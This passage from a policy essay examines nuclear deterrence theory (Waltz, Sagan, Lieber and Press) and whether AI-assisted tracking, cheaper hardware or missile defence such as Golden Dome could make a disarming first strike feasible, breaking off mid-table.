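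Waltz argued that a government facing a nuclear rival can predict what matters about a war without predicting its course. It only has to know that the enemy could probably deliver some warheads, because each one could destroy a city. It may be quite wrong about whether it would lose two cities or ten, but it will avoid the war either way. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990), Waltz described this as the difference between conventional and nuclear logic, and concluded that nuclear weapons could give countries security at a reasonable cost.

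Critics doubted that a country would retaliate once its cities were gone, since retaliation could not bring them back and might provoke another attack. Waltz replied that deterrence depends on the attacker's decision. He argued that the attacker cannot be sure its victim will hold back, and will not risk everything on a guess. He also expected the defender to care more about the outcome than the attacker.

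The same uncertainty affects an attack on the weapons themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee destroying them all. That would have been an excellent result for an ordinary air raid, but the surviving nuclear missiles might have destroyed American cities.

Waltz inferred that arms races between nuclear powers were pointless. Tanks have to fight other tanks, so the number a country needs depends on how many its enemy has. A nuclear force that only has to retaliate needs enough weapons to do unacceptable damage, and any more are useless. The same reasoning supports minimal deterrence, the view that a small nuclear force able to survive attack deters as well as a large one.

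### Six conditions for nuclear peace

Waltz listed three requirements for a deterrent force, which are the first three conditions below. He also took the other three for granted.

1. Survival: part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and launch one of its own.
2. No need to fire early: the force's survival must not depend on launching it in response to what may be a false alarm.
3. Control: nobody must be able to set the weapons off by accident or use them without authority.
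4. No obsolescence: a rival's newer missiles must not make older ones useless.
5. No breakthrough in defence: neither side can stop most of the other's missiles.
6. A wide margin for error: the expected damage must be so great that a rough estimate is enough to deter.

The word "appear" in condition 1 matters because the force deters only through what an attacker believes. A country with ten real weapons and ten dummies might be safe if its enemy could not tell which were which.

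Condition 4 goes back to Brodie. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose guns were so powerful that they made every older battleship obsolete, because battleships had to fight each other. Missiles do not have to fight each other, so an old one can still destroy a city after the enemy has built a better one. It must first survive an enemy missile attack, but Waltz thought that was a much simpler problem. He mentioned condition 5 only as an exception, writing that new technology would not upset the balance "short of an antiballistic missile (ABM) breakthrough".

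Condition 6 makes condition 1 easier to meet. If two surviving warheads can do unacceptable damage, an attacker has to destroy practically the whole force. If the attacker would accept the loss of twenty cities, the defender needs many more warheads to survive.

### Would the weapons survive and get through?

Critics attacked condition 1 long before Waltz listed it. In the late 1950s, the journalist Richard Rovere argued that ten hydrogen bombwould be enough to deter the Soviet Union, however many it had. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter objected that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Wohlstetter argued that even if the bombers were kept in extremely strong shelters at ten different bases, they would probably not reach their targets after a massive first strike. He added that shelters for the enemy's people might keep the damage from ten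 bombs within tolerable limits.

Waltz agreed that the weapons had to survive an attack but thought this was fairly easy to arrange, since warheads are small and a country can hide and move them. An attacker would have to know how many there were and where, and be sure that the defender wouldn't move or fire them before they were hit. This argument is strong for a country with weapons on trucks or at sea, but it was less convincing for the American bombers of the 1950s, which stood at a limited number of known airfields.

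### Sagan: the military may not do what the state needs

In *More Will Be Worse*, his half of a book he wrote with Waltz, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that Waltz had left out the people who look after the weapons. Waltz assumed that governments would meet the conditions for deterrence because doing so was obviously in their interest. But large organisations follow fixed routines and protect their own budgets, and the parts of a military often want different things, so a general can do his job well and still leave the country less safe.

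Sagan's first requirement for stable deterrence was that a state with nuclear weapons must not attack a rival that is still building them. He thought military officers were more likely than civilians to want such a preventive war because they tend to expect war sooner or later and prefer attacks they can plan in advance. They also learn to think of victory as defeating enemy forces, and leave the aftermath to politicians. In 1954, a study group working for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the United States consider starting a war with the Soviet Union before Soviet nuclear forces grew too strong. President Eisenhower ruled out preventive war later that year.

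Military interests can also get in the way of condition 1. Many American admirals were slow to support missile submarines, which would take money from the ships they already wanted. Civilian advisers had to press for the submarines, which became the hardest part of the American force to destroy.

Sagan drew some of his best evidence about control from the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October 1962, the crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California test-launched a long-range missile over the Pacific. The Air Force had scheduled the test before the crisis, and nobody had thought to cancel it. The Air Force had also fitted other missiles at the base with nuclear warheads for possible use against the Soviet Union, and Soviet observers who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for an attack.

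Waltz answered that soldiers often dislike uncertainty as much as civilians do, and that leaders refuse to order the nuclear attacks their generals prepare. He also expected new nuclear states to have small arsenals that were easier to look after. In 1954, officers suggested a preventive war and Eisenhower, a civilian president, rejected it, which supports both Sagan and Waltz. But Eisenhower had been a five-star general and had firm control over his military, and Sagan doubted that the leaders of many new nuclear states would have as much control.

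Sagan's examples also show that a state can improve one condition while worsening another. Sagan wanted nuclear powers to store warheads in pieces, away from their missiles. That makes an accident or theft less dangerous but could also make the weapons easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Conversely, Brodie's independent commander could retaliate after an attack had killed the president, but he would also have more power to start a war without permission.

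### Why did the superpowers keep racing?

The Cold War arms buildup is hard to explain if Waltz was right about arms races. The American stockpile reached about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile reached about 40,000 in the 1980s. Both governments also spent heavily on making missiles more accurate, which helps in attacking missile silos but matters little for threatening cities.

Waltz blamed nuclear competition on human error and folly. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued instead that governments had good reasons to compete. A secure arsenal is difficult to build, and an enemy's new technology can make it vulnerable again. Governments also can't be sure how much damage would deter an enemy. In the 1960s, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara wanted to be able to destroy at least a fifth of the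 Soviet Union's population and half of its industry. Waltz called such figures absurdly high but could not show what smaller number would have been enough. Some countries also want nuclear weapons to stop a stronger conventional army, and for that they may need more than the ability to destroy cities as a last resort.

In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green found that American officials in the second half of the Cold War did not treat the nuclear stalemate as permanent. They tried to use American strengths in technology to gain an advantage, and they worried that allies and rivals would see a smaller or weaker arsenal as a sign of decline. In an earlier article, Green and Austin Long found that Soviet leaders took the American effort seriously and doubted that their own forces would remain secure.

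Waltz died in 2013, so he never answered these two books. His earlier work suggests he would have replied that governments may waste money on weapons and still be afraid to use them, and that neither superpower became confident enough to attack the other. That is a good defence of his prediction about war, but not of his prediction about arms races. Leaders who think a rival might one day be able to disarm them will keep competing, even if the rival is still far from able to do so.

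### Did the conditions ever fully hold?

The Soviet nuclear force was most vulnerable to a first strike around 1961, when it had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. During the Berlin crisis that September, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, outlined a surprise attack by a few dozen bombers that might have destroyed most of the Soviet long-range force. Some weapons might have survived, and Kennedy did not order the attack. Condition 1 barely held physically, but doubt about destroying the whole force was enough to make an attack look reckless. Moscow could also have hit Western Europe with its many shorter-range weapons.

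The Soviet Union later had thousands of warheads that could reach the United States, but its submarines were not always as well hidden as Waltz's argument suggests. American submarines repeatedly followed them, sometimes for weeks. Better missiles also threatened older ones in their silos, so condition 4 could fail even if no missiles intercepted others in flight. But the United States would have had to destroy the submarines, silos and bombers almost at once, and no American president had good reason to think this would work.

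Condition 2 held better for each arsenal as a whole than for some of its weapons. Both superpowers kept missiles in silos that they could launch before incoming warheads arrived. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded data from a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found no sign of an attack. The United States had submarines at sea that could retaliate later, so it did not need to launch on a warning alone, but it had kept the option.

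Condition 3 did not fully hold. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb completed several of its arming steps, and a government safety engineer later judged that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

Nuclear peace has therefore lasted even though several of its conditions were only partly met. Waltz could say this shows that deterrence is robust, because even a poorly protected force made its enemies afraid to attack. Sagan compared the Cold War to a walk across thin ice that two countries survived once. History alone cannot show which view is right, because nobody knows how many such crises and accidents would have ended in war if they had happened again.

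The critics' evidence is strongest on accidents and arms races. It is weaker on deliberate attack, because no government is known to have believed that it could disarm a nuclear-armed rival and escape serious retaliation. One government came closest to believing this in 1961, but its planners' doubts were enough to stop them. Tens of thousands of extra warheads never removed such doubts, but AI might, for example by improving counterforce technology.

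## Could AI let one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces?

Waltz expected nuclear weapons to survive an attack because a country can hide and move them. Spy satellites made missile silos easy to find in the 1960s, but they were much less useful for finding submarines and mobile launchers, which have kept retaliation likely ever since. AI is good at picking faint patterns out of large amounts of data, so it might make these easy to find too. How much this would matter depends on what share of the weapons an attacker has to destroy.

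### How complete does a strike have to be?

If a state has 100 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, an average of five will survive. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the odds of another, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 per cent (0.95^100).

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 600 survives |
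|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 94% |

The last column is included because China's arsenal is growing. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates that it grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and will perhaps reach 1,000 by 2030. To keep the same odds of success against an arsenal six times as large, an attacker has to cut its failure rate to about a sixth.

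Launchers are a better count of the attacker's targets than warheads, because one missile can carry several warheads and the attacker only has to hit the launcher. This gives the attacker fewer targets but makes each miss much worse. By Pimpale's figures, a missile submarine may carry up to 20 missiles with as many as eight warheads each, so an attacker that missed one submarine could face up to 160 warheads.

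### Silos

A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground, and its location is known. The missile inside is protected because the silo can withstand anything but a very close nuclear explosion and because the missile can be launched within minutes.

Better accuracy has made the first protection much weaker. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an International Security policy brief that Lieber and Press based on their article *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). If each shot is independent, an attacker who wants a 99 per cent chance of destroying one silo needs 49 warheads at the old accuracy and two at the new one. To have that chance against each of 200 silos, the attacker needs 9,800 warheads at the old accuracy and 400 at the new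 one.

Lieber and Press concluded that a plausible strike could now eliminate a force of 200 silos. Their figures come from unclassified models, and the table above gives reason for some caution about the word "eliminate". With two warheads per silo, about two silos would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13 per cent. Three warheads per silo would raise that chance to 82 per cent.

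AI isn't needed to find missile silos, but it could improve guidance software. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads and kill fewer civilians. Pimpale cites a 1986 study that estimated fallout from an attack on American silos would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. He thinks very small, very accurate warheads might reduce the deaths to tens of thousands, which could make leaders more willing to order a strike. No country is known to have an intercontinental missile accurate enough for this, and the estimate excludes deaths from retaliation.

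The defender can respond by launching its missiles before the attacker's arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but a missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in ten minutes or less. Leaders who plan to launch in that time will have very little chance to recognise a false alarm. A safer response is to build more silos than missiles, because an attacker that does not know which silos are empty has to hit them all. China has built more than 300 new silos since about 2020.

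### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also keep long-range missiles on large trucks. In peacetime most of these trucks sit in garrisons, where they are as easy to hit as parked aircraft. In a crisis they drive out and hide in forests, in tunnels and under bridges, moving at night or under cloud cover.

The truck's safety depends on how long the enemy loses sight of it. Pimpale reports that radar satellites, which work through cloud, pass over a given area about every half hour. At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck can get 30 kilometres away in that time, so if it could go in any direction, it might be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres. If the satellites passed every five minutes, the area would be 36 times smaller, at about 79 square kilometres. In most unclassified studies, the attacker bombards the whole area where the truck might be, so a smaller area requires far fewer warheads.

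In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved since then, and in 2028 the United States plans to launch the first of a new group of satellites for tracking moving vehicles. AI could go through the pictures, which already arrive faster than human analysts can study them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that software could learn to recognise Chinese launchers from images of parades in Beijing. But Pimpale thinks a country could build enough satellites to watch every road without any lead in AI, so AI would help but wouldn't be a breakthrough.

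The defender's best countermeasures are simple. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and a layer of cloth over the mesh blocks cameras. Dummy trucks give the attacker more targets to follow. Pimpale expects a defender to need only weeks or months to put such measures in place, so he thinks the attacker would try to keep its tracking system secret until it was ready to strike.

He adds that the attacker could then look for exhaust fumes leaking through the mesh, and the defender could seal and ventilate the tunnels. By that point the trucks would be confined to an expensive network of shelters, like the one the United States planned for its MX missile and abandoned in 1981. Pimpale sees this as a partial victory for the attacker, because the trucks would no longer be cheap or free to roam. But such a network could still be a very good deterrent. The MX plan would have hidden 200 missiles among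 4,600 shelters, and an attacker that could not tell which shelters were occupied would have had to destroy all of them.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets because seawater blocks radar and radio almost completely. Searchers have to rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they are hard to hear over the ocean's background noise. In February 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

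The Soviet submarines that American submarines followed during the Cold War were noisier. To reach the Atlantic, many also had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States had microphones on the seabed. Pimpale quotes an American commander of the mid-1980s who said his fleet knew where every Soviet missile submarine in the Pacific was. He also quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that the United States could not be sure of finding even China's fairly noisy submarines at the start of a crisis.

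AI could improve the search by combining weak clues from many instruments. Each instrument has a serious limit of its own:

- Radar satellites may pick up the wake of a submarine, but mainly if it is moving fast or close to the surface.
- Lasers in orbit could detect a submarine down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud or ice.
- Magnetic detectors can sense its steel hull, but the signal falls with the cube of distance, so twice as far away it is only an eighth as strong.
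- Underwater drones could follow a submarine out of port, but most can't travel far or report back without giving themselves away.

In 2017, Chinese researchers reportedly built a magnetic submarine detector with a range of 6 kilometres, which would cover about 113 square kilometres of sea. Winter-Levy puts the area to search at tens of millions of square miles. To watch just ten million square miles continuously, a state would need roughly 230,000 such detectors, even if their coverage didn't overlap.

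Pimpale is more hopeful about detecting neutrinos, particles that stream out of a submarine's nuclear reactor and pass through any shielding. Physicists recently detected reactor neutrinos using only three kilograms of detecting material, where older detectors had needed tonnes. But their detector was about 20 metres from the core of a Swiss power station and counted only a few hundred neutrinos in four months. At 20 kilometres the signal would be a million times weaker, and weaker still from a submarine's much smaller reactor. Pimpale calls a practical detector speculative.

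Pimpale and Winter-Levy both cite a 2025 study by Tom Stefanick, who examined new ways of hunting and hiding submarines and expected the hiders to gain more over the next twenty years. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for including American missile submarines among the forces at growing risk. This objection is fair, though it covers only American submarines. The best evidence that an enemy can track missile submarines comes from American tracking of Soviet ones during the Cold War, when the United States had advantages in geography and quiet engineering that no rival has had against it.

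A defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. It can also keep its submarines in home waters and have its navy chase away anything that follows them, as Russia and China do. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon relays Andrew Lim's suggestion that missile submarines could operate in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Enemy submarines could not follow them there, but a lake is a much smaller area to search from above.

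China's submarines are probably easier to threaten than America's. China has only six that carry long-range nuclear missiles, and not all of them are at sea at once. An attacker would have to find a few submarines in known waters, instead of searching two oceans as it would for America's.

### Bombers

Bombers on the ground are easy to find and damage. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and used them to destroy strategic bombers at their bases. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst's estimate that a 500-dollar drone could destroy an aircraft worth tens of millions. Russia had warned that it might respond to a conventional attack on its strategic forces with nuclear weapons, but it did not do so.

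AI could let such drones find their targets without a pilot or a radio link, so one team could attack many airfields at once. But Ukraine was not trying to disarm Russia, whose missiles and submarines were untouched. If it had threatened those too, the nuclear warning might have been much more serious.

A state can protect its bombers by spreading them over more airfields, building shelters or keeping some in the air. The United States kept armed bombers in the air during the 1960s and stopped in 1968, after one crashed in Greenland and scattered radioactive material over the ice. Bombers also have to get through air defences, so losing them would weaken a state's deterrent less than losing any other part of its nuclear force.

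### Pimpale's case for a complete strike

Pimpale (2026) presents the most detailed case that AI could make all this work together, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* and a longer, earlier assessment. He considers only the United States and China as attackers, and asks whether a strike would be technically possible in the mid-2030s.

Pimpale's most promising version is a surprise attack in peacetime. Most of the defender's weapons would then be in silos, garrisons, ports and airfields, and the attacker would only have to find the few submarines at sea. The attack could still succeed if it missed some of these, as long as missile defences stopped the surviving weapons. A public threat might even make a strike unnecessary, because the defender might give in if it believed it had no chance. But the defender would then know which forces to protect, and Pimpale admits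 that protecting them tends to be easier than threatening them.

Even a surprise attack would have to hit many targets. In a 2006 study that Pimpale draws on, Lieber and Press counted 799 targets that the United States would have to hit in Russia and assigned 2,890 warheads to them. That is nearly twice the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side until it expired in February 2026. An attacker with more accurate weapons would need fewer warheads, but it would still have to prepare submarines, missiles and perhaps bombers over several months without anyone noticing. Pimpale calls this coordination by far the biggest uncertainty in the first part of the attack, because the defender would hide its trucks and submarines if the plan leaked.

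Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has so far prevented a disarming strike. He expects AI to do most of the design, testing and paperwork in aerospace, and to cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten. A defender without such AI would still pay the old prices, so if it built more launchers, the attacker could build the means to destroy them for less.

His evidence for the saving includes the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending and administration about 21 or 22 per cent. The rest, 31 to 51 per cent, was the cost of producing what they sold. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks this is possible because suppliers' prices also include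 a lot of design and testing. An instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over 100,000 dollars, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Such savings may be possible on specialised instruments made in small numbers, but he gives less reason to expect them on propellant, metal and assembly.

### Can better sensors beat better decoys?

Geist, a researcher at RAND, gave the most fundamental argument against the feasibility of a disarming strike in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). It concerns sensor fusion, which is combining reports from many instruments into one picture of where everything is. In Fearon's summary, Geist makes the mathematical claim that missing information and complexity make some sensor-fusion problems too hard for any computer, however intelligent the software.

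If two satellites each report the same ten trucks, there are about 3.6 million ways to pair the reports, and only one is correct. A third satellite raises the number of possible matches to about 13 trillion. A computer can quickly find the best match for two satellites without trying every pairing, but for three or more, no known method is fast in every case.

This doesn't prove that an attacker will fail, and Winter-Levy said he was not sure he would go as far as Geist. A problem can be very hard in the worst case and fairly easy most of the time, and computers often find nearly perfect answers. But a nearly perfect answer, which is good enough for air traffic control, may not be good enough for a disarming strike, where one wrong match can leave a launcher untouched.

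Geist's point about deception seems stronger. A defender can add decoys until the attacker has too few warheads to hit every target or is too unsure which targets are real, and it can use AI to make the decoys more convincing. If the defender has 50 real launchers and 450 dummies that the attacker cannot tell apart, the attacker has to destroy all 500. Better sensors may help the attacker identify some of the dummies, but it has to be right about every target it decides not to hit. The defender can also choose its launchers' routes by rolling dice. Fearon points out that no intelligence could predict such a choice, although a satellite might still see a launcher once it has moved.

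Decoys cost money, and they need crews and routines like those of the real weapons to fool anyone. A rich state with months to prepare could field them more easily than North Korea could. Lieber and Press likewise expect technology to widen the gap between strong and weak nuclear states, but they expect the strong ones to remain able to protect their forces.

### One breakthrough or one flaw

The table of survivors was calculated as if each weapon's fate were independent of the others', which is unlikely. Suppose instead that the whole strike depends on one tracking system. There is a 95 per cent chance that it works and all 100 weapons are destroyed, and a 5 per cent chance that it fails and all 100 survive. Each weapon still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still five. But the chance of a perfect strike rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per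 cent, and the attacker now has a one-in-twenty chance of facing the enemy's whole arsenal.

Real forces fall between these two cases. A new way of detecting wakes could expose every submarine of the same design travelling at the same depth. But a dummy truck that fools the attacker's software once will probably fool it everywhere, and one spy could reveal the entire operation before it begins.

States keep different kinds of nuclear weapons partly so that an attacker would need several breakthroughs to destroy them all. If an attacker needs three, against silos, trucks and submarines, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all three work is about 73 per cent. AI could make these chances less independent, because a system that was very good at research might solve all three problems within a short time, or might make the same hidden mistake in all three.

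### Could an attacker know that the strike would work?

Pimpale and his critics disagree partly about what AI could build, but even more about whether an attacker could know beforehand that a strike would work. Fearon argues that a strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could test them all together. If 1,000 steps all had to go right and each had a 99.9 per cent chance, the strike would have only a 37 per cent chance of success. An attacker can provide backups for many of these steps, so this calculation understates the chance of success. But the backups might share the same flaw, and the attacker could learn this only from a real attack.

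A state could test some parts of such an attack in advance. A navy that claims to know where every enemy submarine is can spend years checking its records against the submarines that return to port. The American commander's confidence in the 1980s presumably rested on this kind of experience. But submarines may behave differently in a war, and tracking them does not show that hundreds of weapons will all arrive on time.

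Doubt about the estimate also limits how much a better system can help. Suppose an AI system estimates a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, which would mean a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. If the president thinks there is one chance in ten that the system is badly wrong, the chance of complete success falls to about 81 per cent. Even if the system's estimate were 100 per cent for every weapon, the chance of complete success could not exceed 90 per cent. Beyond a certain point, a reason to trust the system would help the president more than a higher estimate from it.

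Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who gave the interview jointly with Winter-Levy, asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. She doubted that a president would believe it, or would act on it even if he did. This is a good argument about leaders who are used to human advice, but it would be weaker if the same system had been right about everything else for several years. Even then, success at finding missile-carrying trucks in peacetime would be limited evidence of how the system would perform in a nuclear war.

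The defender may not know what the attacker can do either. Winter-Levy noted that other states would see a country building missile defences or placing many sensors in the sea, but might not notice if it got much better at analysing data it already had. The defender would then have no particular reason to add decoys or send more submarines to sea. Such a hidden improvement seems the most likely way for AI to create a real, if temporary, chance of a disarming strike.

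Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect states that do see the danger to protect their arsenals, even if that makes an accidental war more likely. They might let more officers order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps telling them not to. A weak state could threaten to damage the world's climate by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own soil.

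### How much damage would a leader accept?

An attacker willing to lose some cities would not need a perfect strike. But Winter-Levy said that most academics consider a 90 per cent effective strike on Russia or China almost worthless, because the remaining tenth of the warheads would still devastate the United States. Of 600 Chinese warheads, 60 would survive such a strike. A 95 per cent effective strike would leave 30, which few people would consider a victory.

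The American government has long taken a different view, known as damage limitation. Like Kroenig, its supporters think the size of the loss matters, so it makes sense to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible. Winter-Levy thinks how much damage a country would find unacceptable is a political question that nobody can settle in advance. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists still share Waltz's view that even a small chance of retaliation deters.

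Whether a first strike looks worthwhile depends on what the leader expects to happen without one. Suppose a rival has 100 weapons, each able to destroy one city, and a first strike would leave five. In a calm year, the leader would lose five cities to prevent an attack that probably isn't coming. In a crisis, the leader might think the rival was about to launch all 100. If the leader counted only the cities lost, striking first would look better once the chance of that attack rose above 5 per cent. If AI improved the strike so that only one weapon survived, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent.

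Leaders do not base their decisions on average outcomes, and they might prefer a good chance of peace to the certain loss of five cities. The calculation still shows why Fearon thinks a planned attack in peacetime is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. An AI system that could destroy 95 per cent of a rival's weapons could make a frightened leader more willing to attack, but it would not let its owner dictate terms safely.

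## Could AI block retaliation through missile defence or cyberattack?

An attacker that destroyed 95 of a rival's 100 nuclear weapons could still be hit by the other five. It could prevent this by shooting them down in flight or by keeping the order to fire from reaching the people who would launch them. AI might help with either. The United States has worked on missile defence for more than 65 years and spent about $400 billion on it. Yet the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) concluded that nobody had shown that any of the resulting systems was effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles.

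### Three chances to hit a missile

In the boost phase, the missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. Satellites can easily detect the exhaust, and the missile is still one large target with its warheads on board. But an interceptor has to start close enough to reach the missile before the engines stop. For missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China, interceptors would have to be kept in orbit.

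The midcourse phase, when the warheads coast through space, lasts 20 to 30 minutes on the route from North Korea to the United States. This gives the defender more time, but without air resistance a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. The only system that now protects the continental United States from intercontinental missiles works in this phase, using 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

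The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, about 100 kilometres up, and lasts less than a minute. The air slows the light decoys more than the warhead, so the defender can tell them apart. However, an interceptor can protect only the area around it, so a large country would need many interceptors.

AI could help in midcourse by separating warheads from decoys, but only if sensors record a difference between them, such as in how they cool or wobble. The attacker can also disguise its warheads as decoys, which is often easier than making a decoy that looks like a bare warhead.

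### Interceptors in orbit

Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment most are too far from the launch site to intercept a missile. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculated how many interceptors a defender would need. They took the missile's burn time and subtracted the release time, which is how long the defender takes to detect the launch, judge it a threat and send an interceptor. They then multiplied the remaining time by the interceptor's speed to get its reach.

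Suppose a missile burns for 190 seconds, roughly what Stein and colleagues assume for the missiles in China's new silos. With a release time of 30 seconds, an interceptor flying at 4 kilometres a second can fly for 160 seconds and reach 640 kilometres. If the missile burned for only 100 seconds, the interceptor could reach only 280 kilometres. Each interceptor would then cover about a fifth of the area, so the defender would need about five times as many.

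Stein and colleagues found that the United States would need more than 5,000 interceptors to cover one North Korean base with four launchers if the missiles burned that fast. North Korea may not yet be able to make such missiles. That many interceptors would put only one within reach of each missile, with no spare if it missed. About a fifth of the satellites would fall out of orbit or fail every year.

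AI could reduce the number of satellites needed by making the release faster. Cutting the release time from 45 seconds to 15 would extend the reach against a 100-second missile from 220 to 340 kilometres, which would reduce the number of satellites by more than half. But 15 seconds leaves no real time for a person to decide, and the system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

A rival could cancel the gain by building faster-burning missiles. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate that a missile with a 100-second burn need only be 5 per cent heavier. By another estimate, a 60-second burn would reduce the payload by less than 20 per cent. Against a missile with a 60-second burn, even a defence with a 15-second release would reach only 180 kilometres.

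### The price of one more missile

A defence that works can still lose an arms race if stopping another missile costs much more than building one. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system like the one President Trump has ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit account for about $730 billion of this, according to Defense One (2026). The Space.com article *Cost estimate for Golden Dome missile defense system balloons to $1.2 trillion* reported that this part of the system would have 7,800 satellites and could engage ten missiles launched almost together. That comes to about $73 billion for each missile.

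For comparison, the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that its new Sentinel missile, a notoriously expensive programme, would cost about $141 billion for some 650 missiles, including work on their silos, or a little over $200 million each. Even if AI cut the cost of the satellites tenfold, as Pimpale expects for military hardware in general, and the rival still paid full price for its missile, the defence would cost more than thirty times as much as the missile. This comparison is crude, since the same satellites could also intercept missiles launched later or from elsewhere, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to favour the defender.

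Interceptors on ships and on land are much cheaper. The American navy's SM-3 Block IIA costs nearly $30 million. But stopping a missile with ten warheads could take twenty interceptors, at two shots per warhead, costing about $600 million. Convincing decoys would raise the cost further, and they cost far less than the interceptors fired at them.

Interceptors in orbit would have their best chance against Russia's Sarmat, a heavy missile that burns slowly and takes time to release its warheads. Stein and colleagues estimate that about $4 billion would put up enough satellites to send two interceptors at each of 34 Sarmats. They assume that each interceptor costs $1.3 million, which is unusually cheap. They also count any hit before the last warhead leaves the missile as a success, even though most of the other warheads would already be on their way by then.

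### Golden Dome in late 2026

Trump's January 2025 order for the American programme, Golden Dome, called for a defence against missile attacks from any country, including Russia and China. In September 2026, the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, described a more modest start. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing equipment to defend against states such as North Korea and against a surprise attack on American leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, will depend on new technology.

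Most of the hard work on orbital interceptors is still to come. Twelve companies had passed the first ground tests by August 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, the first flight tests are planned for 2027 and an attempt to destroy a missile in flight for 2029, with purchases possible from 2030. Golden Dome has also tested its command-and-control software several times. Its deputy director said the software had passed "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) found few details of the tests.

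Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years and says outside critics do not understand the design. The Pentagon has refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office on the design, so outsiders cannot check whether he has found a cheaper solution or is planning a smaller system. Defense One reported that he has conceded that interceptors in orbit may be too expensive to build. In November 2026, senators drafting the defence budget asked for an independent estimate and objected to the way the Pentagon was funding the programme. A former defence official doubted that the programme would survive a change of president (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

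The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* makes a fair point that space-based missile defence is more practical than it was in the 1980s. Launches have become much cheaper, and SpaceX already has about 10,500 Starlink satellites in orbit. But the Congressional Budget Office judged that even the trillion-dollar system it costed could not "fully counter a large attack" by Russia or China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

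The first stage would mainly strengthen American deterrence. If American leaders could survive a surprise attack, they would be more likely to retaliate, and an enemy would have less reason to attack. The first stage would not stop Russia or China from retaliating against an American attack.

### Why defence matters most after a first strike

A defence that could not stop a rival's whole arsenal might still stop the weapons that survive a first strike. Suppose the strike destroys 95 of every 100 weapons, as in the earlier survival table, and the defence stops 90 per cent of the rest. Each weapon then has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through (0.05 × 0.1). If the rival starts with 100 weapons, an average of 0.5 get through, and the chance that none does is about 61 per cent (0.995^100).

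| Share destroyed by first strike | Share of survivors intercepted | Average arrivals out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 arrives | Chance that none of 600 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
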